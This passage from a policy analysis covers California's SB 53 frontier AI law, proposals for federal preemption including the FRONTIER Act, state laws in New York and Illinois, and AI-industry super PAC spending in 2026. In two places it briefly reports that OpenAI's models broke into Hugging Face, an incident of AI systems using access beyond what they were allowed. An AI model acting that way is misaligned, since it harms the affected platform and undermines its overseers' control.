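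The change would therefore use up 11 percent of the startup's budget for one month, a real burden, but SB 53 would not impose it. Even if a training run of 10^26 operations cost only $10 million, a deliberately low guess, the startup would have to save its entire budget for 15 years to pay for one. A company that could afford the run would still have only the basic duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

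Thierer and Frazier asked Congress to tailor some requirements to a company's size. SB 53 does this, and Ball cited it as a reason to like the bill. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had wanted a law that ignored company size. The paperwork argument is stronger against state laws without a size threshold.

### First step or substitute

Ball's most lasting worry was that SB 53 would make heavier regulation easier to pass. The law already defines who is covered, names an agency to receive reports and requires a framework. A later legislature could amend it to set how safe a model must be, which would turn the self-regulation Ball liked into ordinary regulation. He expected the sponsors to have "many, many ideas for future AI laws". Other advocates openly wanted more, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wrote that SB 53 "falls far short" of what public safety requires.

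Even without a new statute, courts might also impose some of the liability that lawmakers left out of SB 53. Transformer suggested that judges and juries could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If several developers promised outside testing before release and one company skipped it, an injured person could cite the others' frameworks in a lawsuit.

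The opposite view is that a modest law takes the place of a severe one. California had seriously considered audits, shutdown requirements and liability, but settled for disclosure. The Reason Foundation thought California could be an example to others if the reports helped the state understand and respond to risks, but that legislators might turn to "heavier tools" if the reports became a formality. On that view, free-market supporters of SB 53 have a strong interest in making the disclosures informative.

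Demands for heavier rules came quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add monitoring duties to SB 53, and in September it endorsed California bills on safety assessors and AI auditors. This fits Ball's prediction that the law would give later lawmakers something to build on, but it does not show that SB 53 created the demand. OpenAI made its request a month after its own models broke into Hugging Face, and an incident like that would have produced calls for regulation even in a state with no AI law. Without SB 53 to amend, legislators might have started again from something like SB 1047.

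Ball had already grown more pessimistic about the states. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (January 2026), he complained that lawmakers now called almost any bill a "transparency" measure because it sounded gentler than regulation. One New York proposal would have required all generative AI developers to publish the web address of every source of their training data. Another would have required health insurers to submit the algorithms and training data of the AI systems they used, though an insurer using OpenAI's model would not have them. These bills would have required far more than SB 53, which mostly requires companies to describe their own safety practices.

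He thought a true patchwork of state AI laws was now perhaps likely, and that only broad federal preemption could deal with so many bills. He did not name SB 53 or withdraw his support for it. He and Thierer had differed over California's law four months earlier, but they now agreed that Congress should override most of what the states were proposing.

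## Federal preemption, campaign money and the state laws that followed

By January 2026, Ball and Thierer both wanted Congress to override most state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz, the trade associations and the White House wanted much the same. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 but said it preferred a federal rule. These groups and analysts disagreed about what Congress should require of developers and which state laws it should displace.

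Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more of developers than federal law does, or a floor, which lets states require more but not less. Until late 2026, most people who called for preemption meant a ceiling.

### What a federal rule meant to each side

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball wrote a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years to publish a safety framework, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the requirement. Developers of the most widely used chatbots would also have to publish a description of how they want their models to behave. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that the safety framework requirement built on California's law.

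Ball's draft is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because a developer's framework must state the conditions under which the company would stop training or deploying a model, whereas California lets the developer describe its approach to risk. The draft is more lenient about errors and would let developers correct minor defects within 30 days, a limited version of the right to cure that CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had wanted in SB 53.

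In exchange, states would give up regulating for three years how developers build and release models in the areas of algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Most of SB 53 is about disclosure. The draft bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations", and it is unclear whether a duty already in force counts as new. If it does, the draft would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53's publication rules for three years, but large developers would have owed the public a similar federal document during that time and afterward.

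Ball's spending test would also cover some companies that California's revenue test does not. His example was Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it reaches "superintelligence". If such a company spent $2 billion over three years, earned no revenue and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, Ball's draft would require it to have a safety framework, but SB 53 would not.

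Anthropic's federal proposal, published in July 2025, resembled SB 53 even more closely. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and would have made it illegal to lie about following the framework. Anthropic presented the proposal as a model that Congress, a state or another country could adopt, and did not make it conditional on displacing state laws.

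Andreessen Horowitz released a roadmap for federal legislation in December 2025. The firm wanted Congress to govern how companies develop models and states to police harmful uses. It proposed that developers disclose basic facts such as a model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. SB 53 already requires roughly the same disclosures from the smallest frontier developers it covers. The firm's proposal would therefore have replaced California's basic transparency duties but not its requirements for safety frameworks or published risk assessments.

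The White House sent Congress its own outline on 20 March 2026. According to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), the administration asked lawmakers to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The outline's principles covered child safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and AI education. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute saw it as an attempt "to build a larger tent", while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that it lacked strong accountability for AI companies. Catastrophic risk was not among the subjects AP listed, so Congress could have followed the outline and preempted SB 53 without replacing it with anything similar.

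### Whether SB 53 would work as a national standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" for the country. It identified four gaps: nobody checks whether companies keep their promises, the promises need not meet any standard, no agency can update the rules, and the government has no emergency powers.

The third gap is the best reason to judge a federal law more strictly than a state law with the same text. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 at any time, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree it needs changing. If the computing threshold becomes outdated, as the Reason Foundation feared, California can lower it, but if Congress copied the threshold and preempted state law, only Congress could fix it.

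ARI's other objections apply to SB 53 in California too. ARI expected the state to learn of violations from journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and therefore to catch only egregious ones. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports this prediction, since a watchdog group found the alleged violation by reading OpenAI's published documents.

### The executive order of December 2025

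President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

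The order criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but did not name SB 53, though a draft leaked in November had called California's law complex and burdensome. The order still threatened SB 53 indirectly by directing the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order could only direct federal lawyers to sue and federal agencies to withhold money, so developers still had to comply with SB 53 when it took effect three weeks later.

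The administration's reaction to a Utah bill is better evidence of what it thought of laws like SB 53. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and gave developers the same 15 days to report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. HB 286 also required some chatbot companies to publish child protection plans, so the White House may have objected to more than the frontier rules.

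Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 by the start of December 2026, and Congress had not passed a law preempting it.

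### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, its requirement that developers publish frameworks, and its definition of catastrophe. It also would have required licensed auditors to inspect large developers every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

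BSA supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), although it had attacked mandatory audits in California in August, ten months earlier. The draft called for more frequent audits than California had proposed. BSA may have thought the field had matured, or that audits were worth accepting in exchange for preemption.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the bill's terms from industry, civil society and labor groups. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

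Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It divides developers above 10^26 operations into three tiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and have an independent auditor check its compliance every year.
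- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also let a licensed verification organization assess whether its precautions are good enough.

The FRONTIER Act deals with most of the four gaps ARI identified. It has outside checks, minimum standards for frameworks, and emergency orders that could suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time. But it only partly fixes the problem of updating. A new Commerce Department official could raise the computing threshold but, according to the summary, could not lower it, even though a lower threshold is needed as training costs fall.

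The bill would also change which incidents developers must report. They would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody got hurt. Based on the summary, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under the bill. SB 53 probably did not require that report.

As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office listed SB 53 among the laws the bill targeted. The barred subjects did not include whistleblower protection, so California might have kept its rules on retaliation.

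In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objected that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the market for independent verification would take years to build. His concern about timing was reasonable, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and verifiers would still need to apply, hire staff and begin work. California could lose its power to enforce SB 53 well before the federal replacement was fully working.

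| Proposal | What developers would have to do | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Publish a safety framework and system cards | None specified |
| Ball, 2025 | Publish a safety framework with conditions for stopping | Developer rules in four areas, for three years |
| Andreessen Horowitz, December 2025 | Disclose basic facts about models | Rules on model development |
| White House, March 2026 | Duties on other subjects, such as child safety | Laws it considers too burdensome |
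| Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Publish a framework; audits every six months | Rules on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Publish a framework; annual audits; continuing assessment of the largest developers | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, permanently |

The FRONTIER Act made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

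After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She published a summary of this "floor preemption" on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

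### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the preemption dispute also spent money on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future supported candidates who wanted a single national approach to AI. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First, which received much of its money from Anthropic, backed candidates who favored stricter oversight.

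The published totals measure different things, and only some come from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| Group | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, main committee | $50.3 million | Raised directly, from its FEC filing |
| Leading the Future, whole network | $125 million | Raised in the second half of 2025, by its own account |
| Leading the Future, whole network | At least $54 million | Spent on the midterms, from press reports |
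| Public First Action | $80 million, half from Anthropic | Raised before the election, from press reports |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Spent on the midterms, by its own account |
| Meta's two committees | $65 million | Announced for state contests, not reported as spent |

HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists contributions of $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz in 2025, $25 million from the Brockmans, and an unspecified sum from Ron Conway, an opponent of SB 1047. Meta planned to put $20 million into a committee in California and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

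Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the primary in June. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent more than $8 million against him, according to FEC records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

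Bores's defeat does not show that voters disliked the RAISE Act, because Leading the Future's strategy was to run advertisements on subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Bores's supporters also outspent Think Big almost two to one, so money alone cannot explain the result. Other legislators may still have taken the campaign as a warning that writing a state AI law could bring $8 million of attack advertising.

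Scott Wiener won a seat in the US House. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Leading the Future does not appear to have run a campaign against him like the one against Bores. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, also won with help from Public First. The next Congress will therefore include the lawmakers behind two of the state laws that supporters of preemption criticized most often.

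Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats. It lost several competitive races, including South Carolina's Senate race. Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

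The donors were not simply for or against regulation. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary. Two weeks later, he released a draft that required audits twice a year. Anthropic, which had proposed a federal law much like SB 53, funded a group co-founded by Carson, whose other organization considers SB 53 far too weak a model for federal law.

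### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. ARI cited those provisions as the standards that SB 53 lacked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and a March 2026 amendment replaced most of it with California's approach. New York adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office to oversee developers.

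Illinois built on SB 53 with its own law, SB 315, which includes the independent audits that California's lawmakers had cut from their bill in August 2025. OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

California also took up more AI bills. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct. That would address BSA's complaint that companies had no established way to choose a competent auditor. SB 813 concerns private organizations that would certify AI models under state supervision. An early version offered certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed California bills on auditors and independent assessors.

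The nonprofit Fathom, which had developed the idea of licensed verifiers behind SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act for adopting that idea. Fathom (2026) argued that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite a statute. It also wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe was imminent.

The word "audit" covers two different checks in these proposals. A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while a verifier under the FRONTIER Act checks whether the framework is good enough. For example, xAI's framework of December 2025 set a lenient limit on dishonesty. A compliance auditor would have had to accept that limit because xAI chose it, but a verifier could have called it too weak.

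The second kind of check poses a greater risk to developers, and the FRONTIER Act applies it only to the very largest. Still, support for some form of audit had spread well beyond safety advocates. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and their critics already supported third-party auditing. The endorsements from OpenAI and BSA are consistent with his claim.

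### Convergence or patchwork

State laws on frontier safety have mostly converged. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds. The remaining differences are mostly additional requirements, and the three laws do not conflict. A company can write one framework, hire one auditor to satisfy Illinois, and meet New York's reporting deadline everywhere, though this is more work than complying with SB 53 alone.

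This kind of convergence has a drawback that critics predicted. A company that follows the strictest rule on each point everywhere lets Illinois decide whether it needs an audit and New York decide how fast it reports. If Massachusetts adopted something stricter, companies might have to adjust again. The evidence from 2026 therefore partly supports Dan Burk's objection, which Thierer had revived, although New York's retreat shows that states can also move toward the milder law.

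The patchwork is easier to see in other areas of AI law. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and few of them concerned frontier models. In December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws as an example of conflicting state rules. Some require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Repealing SB 53 would not resolve that conflict.

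CCIA also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what the frontier laws cost.

Delay made a uniform federal rule harder to achieve. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, warned in May 2026 that every new state law would complicate preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). By December, the House bill closest to what industry wanted was becoming a minimum standard that states could exceed. Fiefia planned to bring his Utah bill back in 2027.

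A federal floor would give every state's residents some protection, but companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. SB 53 is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in that it doesn't require audits, but it protects whistleblowers, whom the original FRONTIER bill left out. Trahan's summary leaves open how courts would decide which law is stricter. If they compared the two laws as a whole, California might lose all of SB 53, but if they compared them provision by provision, it could keep the parts that go further than federal law.
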